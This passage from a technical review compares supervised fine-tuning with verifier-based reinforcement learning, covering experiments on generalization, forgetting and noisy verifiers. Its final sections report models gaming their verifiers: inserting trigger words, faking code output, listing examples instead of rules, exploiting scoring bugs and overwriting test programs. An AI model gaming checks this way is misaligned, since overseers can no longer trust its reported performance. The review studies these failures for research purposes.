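SFT can also fail when the dataset contains the solutions a model needs but mixes them with less useful ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study this with parity, where the input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product. Short demonstrations give only the product, while long ones list the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on.

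The long form is easy to learn because each new token depends only on the previous token and one more input. Theorists believe that a neural network needs exponentially many examples to learn to give the product in a single step.

Next-token training reproduces the mixture of demonstrations. If a share $p$ of them are long, the model writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so its sampled answers are right with probability $(1+p)/2$. Greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely next token, can do worse. The most likely first token is $x_1$, which starts every long demonstration and is also the answer in half the short ones. After $x_1$, the model assigns probability $2p/(1+p)$ to continuing and $(1-p)/(1+p)$ to stopping. If $p$ is below 1/3, stopping is more likely, so greedy decoding always gives $x_1$ as the answer and is right half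 the time.

Pass-fail rewards increase the share of long responses. Long responses nearly always pass, while short guesses pass half the time, so each round of fine-tuning the model on only the passing responses doubles the odds of a long response. Starting from 1%, the share of long responses rises to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 39.3% over six rounds. It is then above 1/3, and greedy decoding gets every problem right.

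Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers trained from scratch on lists of 50 numbers. When 25% of the demonstrations were long, greedy accuracy was still at chance after next-token training on more than ten million sequences. GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, then raised it to 100% within a small number of updates. On lists of only 11 or 12 numbers, next-token training eventually succeeded without GRPO.

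They also prove that, for a simplified linear model, the number of training steps grows only polynomially with $d$ if long demonstrations are not exponentially rare. The verifier in the theorem is stricter than the one in these GRPO runs because it checks every running product in a long response.

When 75% of the demonstrations were long, the transformers learned the task from next-token training alone. Someone who knew which solutions to keep could therefore have made imitation work by removing enough of the short ones, without using a reward. Reinforcement learning works only if the model has already learned something from the long solutions. When GRPO started too early, responses sometimes got longer without becoming accurate. On seven-digit multiplication with 10% long demonstrations, the model did not learn the long method in any of three runs during 38 GPU hours of pretraining, so reinforcement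 learning had nothing to amplify.

A pretrained model behaved similarly. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K after removing the intermediate steps from 95% of the solutions. With SFT, accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on the complete solutions. GRPO quickly closed that gap, even when it started after a single pass of SFT, and then surpassed that model's accuracy.

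At first the model learned to write like the few worked solutions, but its later responses looked different from anything in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect the later gains drew on what the model learned in pretraining. In similar experiments on the MATH dataset, the models with the fewest worked solutions improved most. Those models had probably trained heavily on MATH before their release, which makes the results harder to interpret.

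### If the rollouts contain nothing new

A general objection applies to the claim that reinforcement learning helps because of what its rollouts teach. Suppose that people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. By the data processing inequality, scoring new rollouts with that model can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any, because everything the model can predict comes from the original comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that learning a reward first gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly, provided that the reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

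The objection also applies to some forms of RLVR. A dataset of full solutions already contains their final answers, so a verifier that compares rollouts with those answers adds no information to the dataset. The reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeekMath* is close to this case, since it took its questions from the supervised data. A separately built test suite or proof checker, however, can add new information each time it grades a rollout.

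In practice, training a reward model first helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on summarising online posts, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other one. Offline DPO trained on human comparisons. Online DPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons to rank 25 new summaries of each post, then applied the same loss to the best and worst. The table gives the paper's reported win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

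| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO after SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The proposed explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a few successful routes are enough to show that the goal is to get out without walking through walls, whereas learning the right move directly takes examples from every cell. Training tends to find simple reward models from limited data, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that do well under such a reward. Offline training must search a much larger set of policies with the same data. Rollouts help find the policies that do well under a simple reward, but they add no information about people's preferences.

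If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to write, online DPO beat offline DPO by only about one percentage point. With ROUGE-L, a reward that roughly counts how many words of a summary match a reference summary in the same order, online DPO gave no improvement. To judge a summary by ROUGE-L, a model must have learned the reference text, and it could then just write that text out.

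Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries about as well as larger reward models did, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. But the test with two-word summaries doesn't establish the cause on its own, because they differ from ordinary summaries in more than how hard they are to judge. For example, they may leave less room for improvement.

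### Correct demonstrations that waste tokens

Verification can have an advantage over imitation even if judging an answer isn't easier than writing one. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) consider models that may use up to $H$ tokens per problem. A response earns one point for each token left when it reaches the correct answer, so the reward depends on speed as well as accuracy. Every demonstration reaches the correct answer, but some do so directly and others only after failed attempts, and a model that imitates them all learns to reproduce the failed attempts too.

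In the worst case, any method that learns only from $n$ demonstrations falls short of the expert by about $H/\sqrt n$ points, where $H$ is the number of tokens. A simple method that learns from $n$ scored rollouts falls short by at most about $H/n$ points. With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, the gap is about 100 points for demonstrations and at most about 1 point for scored rollouts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

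The result depends on two properties of the starting model. Its solutions to a problem must vary widely in how many tokens they need, which makes them hard to imitate. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing a response clearly better than its own average, since otherwise there would be no better responses for the rewards to reinforce. When Setlur and colleagues tested a Llama model on MATH, about a quarter of its correct responses were better than average by the margin they were looking for.

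The scores in the theorem range from 0 to $H$, so each can carry more information than a pass-fail mark, but the experiments on MATH used right-or-wrong labels. They compared SFT with best-of-$N$ sampling from the starting model, using a trained verifier. With the same amount of training data, best-of-$N$ was about eight times as token-efficient as SFT, and with the same token budget it was about six times as data-efficient.

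However, the SFT data joined several wrong attempts together, followed by a correct one, so the experiment is weak evidence against SFT on concise solutions. SFT beat best-of-$N$ on problems where the starting model's solutions varied little, partly because the trained verifier made mistakes.

### When imitation wins

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Subedi et al., 2025) compares the same two methods on strings of $T$ bits. SFT fits a next-bit rule to $n$ correct strings. Best-of-$N$ leaves the starting model unchanged. It trains a reward model on $n$ of the starting model's strings, each marked pass or fail, and uses the reward model to choose among new samples. Both methods use the same class of rules, which has VC dimension $V$ or, if finite, $K$ members. The table gives results, up to constants and factors of $\log n$, for a mark that depends only on the final bit.

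| Situation | SFT | Best-of-$N$ |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the true rule, and demonstrations follow it | Error of at most about $V\log T/n$ | Error of up to about $VT/n$ |
| Demonstrations follow a true rule outside the class | May never give a correct answer | Can give correct answers, depending on how well the class can predict the marks |
| The class contains the true rule, but demonstrations follow another policy | May be stuck at 50% accuracy with fewer than $KT/2$ demonstrations | Error of at most about $\log K/n$ |

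SFT has the smaller bound when the class contains the rule that generated the demonstrations. Its bound grows only with $\log T$, which is about 7 for 1,000-bit strings, making it more than a hundred times smaller than the bound for best-of-$N$. Every demonstrated bit helps to identify the rule, whereas a mark on the last bit depends on the whole chain of steps before it. With fewer than $VT/2$ scored strings, best-of-$N$ can do badly no matter how many candidates it samples. If the mark instead requires the entire string to be right, the bound for best-of-$N$ also grows only with $\log T$.

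SFT can fail completely when the class of rules it chooses from doesn't contain the true rule, even if another rule in the class would get every final answer right. Suppose the class has two rules. One reproduces the first 99 bits of every 100-bit demonstration but gets the last bit, which is the answer, wrong. The other uses different working and gets the last bit right. SFT chooses the first rule because it makes fewer next-bit errors, whereas pass-fail marks on the last bit would favour the second. The failure comes from the training objective, since the demonstrations do show the correct final bit.

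A language model imitating a much larger model, or people with knowledge it lacks, is probably closer to the table's second situation than to the first. But best-of-$N$ depends on coverage, which is the starting model's chance of giving a correct response. If that chance may be as low as $\alpha$ on some prompts, the error bounds for best-of-$N$ grow roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

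## What happens when both methods are tested on the same tasks?

Imitation should do best when the demonstrations are correct and resemble the test problems. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) sets up almost exactly those conditions. Each of its 1,877 synthetic problems describes a faulty neural network training run, including its settings, performance figures and log excerpts. The model must name the fault, work out quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part of the answer and gives partial credit.

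The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. SFT made two passes through 1,200 problems with perfect answers from the program that generated the problems. GRPO ran for 60 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, and used the same program's scores as rewards. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on 200 hard problems and on 241 problems with unfamiliar wording and new variants of the faults.

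| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg committed to testing how much GRPO adds after SFT on problems that involve calculation or interacting faults. GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar set (0.02 to 0.68).

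Their explanation is that SFT left GRPO few score differences to learn from. After SFT, the model still fell short of full marks on 160 of the hard problems, and on 95 of those its three test rollouts all got the same score. If a model makes the same mistake in all eight rollouts of a training group, every advantage is zero. Sampling would then rarely correct the remaining errors, as in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's base model barrier.

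Sagtani and Garg present this as a hypothesis, and three matching scores are fairly weak evidence for it. If a model avoids a mistake in one rollout out of ten, three rollouts will all have the same outcome 73% of the time, but eight will only 43% of the time, which means many training groups would still contain a difference. Different mistakes can also earn the same partial credit.

The GRPO runs were also short, at 60 steps and at most 960 problems, which is less than one pass through the training set. Each run used a single random seed. The demonstrations contained no errors and took no human effort to write, which is rare outside synthetic tasks. The reward gave partial credit, so the experiment doesn't test pass-fail rewards directly. A strict pass-fail reward would have given the starting model even fewer successes to learn from. The results are a good reason to use accurate demonstrations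 first where they exist, but they don't show that longer training on rewards would fail.

### The same model as author and as judge

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found that verifier-based training outperformed SFT in an experiment on instruction following. Their prompts contain requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and the IFEval benchmark checks such requirements with fixed rules. Both methods started from Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. For SFT, the model learned to imitate responses from a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. For reinforcement learning, the model trained with GRPO for 500 steps while another language model judged its responses.

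In the main version, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist of the prompt's requirements, and the reward is the share of yes answers. In another version, the judge gives a single yes or no for the whole response, so the reward is pass-fail, though it comes from a judge that makes mistakes.

| Training | IFEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% |
| SFT on responses from GPT-OSS-120B | 81.9% | 83.6% |
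| GRPO, checklist, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| GRPO, single yes or no, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 80.8% | below 89.6% |
| GRPO, checklist, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 85.0% | 90.2% |
| GRPO, single yes or no, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 85.6% | 88.0% |

Dash and colleagues emphasise that checklist training beat SFT even with the smaller judge. That result reflects both partial credit and reinforcement learning, because training on single verdicts from the same judge did slightly worse than SFT. The closest comparison for pass-fail marks uses GPT-OSS-120B both to write the SFT responses and to judge. Imitating its responses gave 81.9%, while training on its single verdicts gave 85.6% and avoided the loss in mathematics. An accurate checker might do better still, since training on IFEval's own rules gave 88.9%.

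Several factors could explain the gap between the two experiments' results. Command R7B already scored 73.9% before training, so GRPO had plenty of good responses to reinforce. GRPO also ran for more than eight times as many steps. The demonstrations were another model's responses instead of perfect answers.

### Do demonstrations teach the rule or only the examples?

The drop in mathematics after SFT is a failure of retention, where training on one task harms performance on others. A model can also fail to generalize, meaning it can't apply what it learned to a changed version of the same task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested generalization with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images.

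In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model had to give compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows scores under the changed rules. For navigation, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

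| Task | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

It makes sense that performance collapsed after SFT, because every demonstration followed the same rule, so a model could fit them perfectly while ignoring the sentence that stated it. The gains from reinforcement learning are hard to attribute to pass-fail rewards alone, because the verifier also returned a message after each attempt and the model could try again. With equal compute, training with up to ten rounds of checking raised the score on the changed card rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for training with one round.

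Reinforcement learning also failed without any prior SFT, because the model rambled and the verifier couldn't find an answer to score. It failed again when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, because the model kept applying the old rule.

Later work suggests that the demonstrations were too narrow. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) varied the prompts during SFT, and the model could then handle new versions of the instructions. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped it with harder problems, such as using five cards instead of four. Together, the two changes matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of reasoning.

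SFT experiments often use less data as well. Reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per prompt trains on eight responses to each problem, while SFT may train on only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did about as well as GRPO in math but worse on the other tasks.

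The gap nearly closed when SFT used as many correct responses as the GRPO run had produced, about 39,000. It closed completely when SFT also used about 98,000 incorrect responses, matching the total number of GRPO rollouts. With that much data, SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than GRPO.

That best mixture depended on a finished GRPO run. Like Sheng and colleagues' experiment with saved rollouts, the result shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning found, but not that imitation alone could have found it. Matching the number of training examples also doesn't equalize the amount of sampling, since Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem to build the smaller datasets.

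Answer format may also account for part of the gain on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2%, the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's responses 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the lowest score is probably due to answers that the test software couldn't read. If the twelve tasks count equally, MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 points of GRPO's 10-point gain.

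### Does SFT have to cause forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks for catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. The GRPO runs used pass-fail rewards and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new tasks and keeping earlier abilities. GRPO improved the model on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT models that reached the same level lost a substantial part of their earlier performance.

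They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's responses to the new task move from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71% in the language models.

The toy experiment trained a small network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any answer with the right parity counted as correct. SFT on arbitrary correct digits caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which let the network keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

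Negative examples seem to matter less than where the training text comes from. On the chemistry questions, a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that learned from both correct and incorrect responses behaved like SFT.

The KL explanation doesn't fit every result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case where the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further, as measured by KL divergence. This finding comes from one setting, and confirming it would take more models and tasks.

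A more practical objection is that researchers often choose SFT settings for performance on the new task alone. *Retaining by Doing*, by Howard Chen and colleagues, reported that SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reran four of those comparisons and added SFT runs with learning rates between a tenth and a fifth of the earlier value and batches of 16 or 32 examples instead of 128. Each cell in the table gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points.

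| Model and new task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler SFT matched GRPO when the larger model was trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GRPO kept an advantage in the other comparisons, although gentler SFT gained more on IFEval with the small model. Most of the damage from SFT was therefore avoidable in these experiments.

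Joshi, Srebro and Malach did not rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*. Poor settings are less likely to explain those results, since Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings, though they may not have tried gentle enough ones. Poor settings could more easily explain the loss in mathematics that Dash and colleagues found after SFT. In further experiments, Joshi, Srebro and Malach found that most forgetting appeared when a model had to write code, solve math problems or follow instructions. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, so the model may still have some of the knowledge it seemed to lose.

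The source of the demonstrations matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models after SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is closely related to Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training data, the fine-tuned Qwen model even outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning.

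Only some of these experiments directly test pass-fail rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues used a binary reward, and Hou and colleagues rewarded correct final answers. Sagtani and Garg gave partial credit, as did Dash and colleagues in their main runs, where a learned judge assigned it. Chu and colleagues used a verifier that returned messages as well as rewards. The amount of training also varied widely. GRPO produced 7,680 rollouts in Sagtani and Garg's main runs and about 138,000 in Hou and colleagues' experiment, so Sagtani and Garg's small gain is weak evidence about how much GRPO would help at the larger scale.

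### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Pass-fail training can raise accuracy by making correct responses more frequent on problems the model already solved occasionally. Researchers test whether it also adds abilities by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Suppose a starting model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises this to 90% on 70% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Accuracy with one attempt rises from 20% to 63%. With eight attempts, however, the starting model solves 83% of the problems and the trained model only 70%.

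Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to the summary in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the trained models often did better with few attempts, but the starting models could make up much of the difference with many. This suggests that training mainly made sampling more efficient, and may have narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

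By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning led to success on tasks the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. The two findings could both be right if new abilities take longer training to appear. A model that fails every attempt may also still have a small chance of success, as with the earlier measurements on Qwen3-8B. For anyone who can make only a few attempts, though, making such a rare success common is as useful as adding a new ability.

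Sun and colleagues studied how much search a starting model needs to match a trained one. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 24 ways of sampling responses to MATH500. With up to four attempts, the trained model did better under all 24. With eight attempts, the starting model had caught up under two of them, and with 16 attempts, under 13. By freely choosing the starting model's sampling method and number of attempts, they could approximate the trained model's whole performance curve.

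They also fitted a rule in which the starting model needs about $\alpha N^\beta$ attempts to match $N$ attempts by the trained model. For this model, the rule predicted the trained model's scores on four benchmarks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. One simple baseline did about as well, so the evidence for this formula is weak.

The study supports Yue and colleagues' interpretation for ordinary training runs, but it can't settle the disagreement with *ProRL* because it usually allowed no more than 16 attempts per problem and did not test prolonged reinforcement learning. Pass@k is also a poor measure of reasoning on some benchmarks. For example, GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

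A model can also get worse at some of the problems it trains on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks performance on 500 math problems from the training set during reinforcement learning. Gains on some problems kept growing, but so did losses on others. The losses limited the improvement in pass@1, and pass@32 fell.

### Why correct answers become less varied

A pass-fail reward scores a model that always writes the same correct solution as highly as one that writes fifty different correct solutions. Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this helps explain the loss of diversity. One way to keep the variety is to remove the starting model's failures and leave the relative probabilities of its passing responses unchanged. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. It is closer to the starting model $\pi_0$ than any other distribution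 whose responses always pass.

A KL penalty should favour the filtered model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

which approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the starting pass rate. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient can find the closest fully correct policy even without a penalty, but their theorem assumes a convex family of policies.

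Real language models may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it can require coordinating choices that are far apart in the text, while writing one memorised answer is much easier. Dymetman argues that as $\beta$ shrinks, the pressure for a higher pass rate therefore pushes the model towards a few correct responses. A small example illustrates this argument, which is qualitative and not a theorem.

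Responses in the example are three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a response passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses pass, and the starting model passes about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third.

With $\beta=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the other six passing responses.

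Perfect accuracy required the fall from nine responses to three, because a model with this handicap can pass every time only if it uses at most three. The further fall to one must have come from the gradient steps. With a small $\beta$, the objective is higher when the model keeps all three passing responses, because spreading probability over them has a smaller KL penalty than always writing one. Dymetman found a similar collapse at small $\beta$ in a model without the handicap, even though that model could have represented the filtered model exactly.

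Imitation avoids the collapse in this example but gains little accuracy. Dymetman also calculated the handicapped model that best fits the filtered distribution, which is the model SFT would produce given unlimited passing responses from the starting model. It keeps much more of the variety but passes only 39% of the time.

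## What if the checker makes mistakes or measures only part of what matters?

Most of the theory so far assumes a verifier that never errs, but real verifiers often do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare final answers tend to reject correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because they differed from the stored answer in language, format or notation. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect solutions. For 28.5% of the software repair tasks in one sample, researchers could find a patch that passed the tests but that they knew was wrong.

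How a checker's mistakes affect training depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn to exploit. Even a checker that marks answers accurately may not measure everything the trainer cares about, such as whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### Random errors

Suppose the verifier passes a wrong response with probability $a$ and fails a correct one with probability $b$, whatever else is true of the response. A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is

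$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b.$$

If a verifier passes a share $a$ of wrong responses and fails a share $b$ of correct ones, the gap between its pass rates for correct and wrong responses is $1-a-b$. A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. When a share $p$ of responses is correct, the verifier passes a share $a+(1-a-b)p$ of all responses. Subtracting this share from the reward as a baseline gives correct responses an average advantage of $(1-a-b)(1-p)$ and wrong ones $-(1-a-b)p$. Verifier errors therefore multiply both average advantages by $1-a-b$.

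For example, let $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, so the factor is 0.7. In the earlier toy case, with one right response at probability 0.25 and one wrong response at 0.75, the average update falls from 0.1875 to 0.131. The update's variance rises only slightly, from 0.047 to 0.050. Estimating the average update with the same relative precision therefore takes about 2.2 times as many rollouts.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which makes errors more damaging on hard prompts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap in advantage between good and bad responses becomes $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy marks. With the same error rates as before and large groups, errors shrink the gap from 2.3 to 1.6 at a pass rate of 25%, but from 10 to 2.3 at a pass rate of 1%. At the 1% pass rate, 1,000 responses include about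 10 correct ones, and the verifier passes about 8 of those along with about 99 of the 990 wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues model training as a competition between good and bad solutions to a prompt. If $1-a-b$ is positive, the good solutions eventually take over, so errors only slow learning. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the bad solutions take over. When they added artificial errors to the marks while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, accuracy rose or fell as they had predicted.

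Real training runs have limited budgets, though, so slower learning often means a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in those experiments, a factor of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. The GRPO formula may partly explain the difference. On a prompt with a 5% pass rate, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$ give an advantage gap of 0.94, while $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$ give 0.62, because frequent false passes increase the standard deviation of the rewards.

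The factor also poorly predicts how much noise a particular model can tolerate. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH500 score fell only from 75.9% to 72.0% when the marks on 40% of questions were flipped, which gives a factor of 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the marks flipped, even though the factor was higher, at 0.4.

Wrong reference answers can do more lasting damage than random flips, because the same wrong answer is rewarded every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Five improved algorithms did no better than GRPO on the mislabelled data, and correcting the labels was the only remedy that worked.

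False fails are easier to fix. In one method that Gupta and Joshi review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only the responses that the rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. However, the study did not report how often the second checker passed wrong answers.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an otherwise perfect verifier to which they added errors with a fixed pattern. Without the added errors, training raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

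In one run, the verifier passed any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python" instead, the model learned to write code and make up its output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

The difference depends largely on how often the behaviour associated with the trigger appears before training, and whether responses with that behaviour are better or worse than average. A common behaviour that accompanies bad arithmetic leads to collapse, while one that accompanies good arithmetic leads to a plateau, because eventually almost every response passes and the marks no longer distinguish between them. A rare trigger that accompanies bad arithmetic tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

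The verifier's initial error rate can therefore be misleading. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, accuracy plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side produced fewer false passes at the start but a worse final model, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

Systematic false fails did much less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

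Using an accurate verifier on some steps also helped. Every tenth step was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing collapse required every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger because it still earned a reward on the other steps.

Models never learn to exploit many of the errors that checkers naturally make. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with incomplete unit tests. Close to half of the reward from false passes went to programs with real bugs, yet performance on held-out tests stayed within the margin set in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

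### Passing the test without finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) documents a case in which models found a way to pass the verifier without doing the task. The task is to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. The verifier checks only that the model's rule gives each train in the examples the right label, so a model can pass by listing every train with its label instead of finding a rule.

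Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, took the shortcut, while models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not. On hard tasks, one model took it up to 74% of the time. In a training experiment with the same kind of verifier, the reward began to diverge from true performance after about 250 steps.

A mark on the rule itself, or one sentence of written feedback, would have exposed the shortcut, since anyone reading the response can see that it is a list. The researchers kept pass-fail marks but added a second test, which renames the objects without changing the logical structure of the task. A general rule still passes after the renaming, but a list of particular trains fails. Training with this second test kept the reward close to true performance, so in this case the trainer needed a better test but not necessarily more detailed feedback.

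Similar behaviour appears on practical tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they appeared to understand what users wanted.

Supervised fine-tuning can pass an exploit on to a new model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, models could overwrite the program that tested them. Six models were first fine-tuned on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the solutions by true performance, instead of by the flawed verifier's marks, removed the inherited cheating.

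### Gains from random rewards

A rising score doesn't prove that the model learned from the verifier's judgments. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If the verifier passes every response with the same probability, then $a=1-b$ and the factor $1-a-b$ is zero, so the simple theory predicts no systematic improvement.

One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen but did little for Llama or made it worse, and that the prompt format probably made Qwen's starting score understate its ability. Another explanation is that GRPO's limits on each update favour responses the model already tends to give. *Exploration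 vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. The paper's training data did not appear among Qwen's listed training sources. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, those limits had too little effect to explain the gains, which also appeared in other model families.

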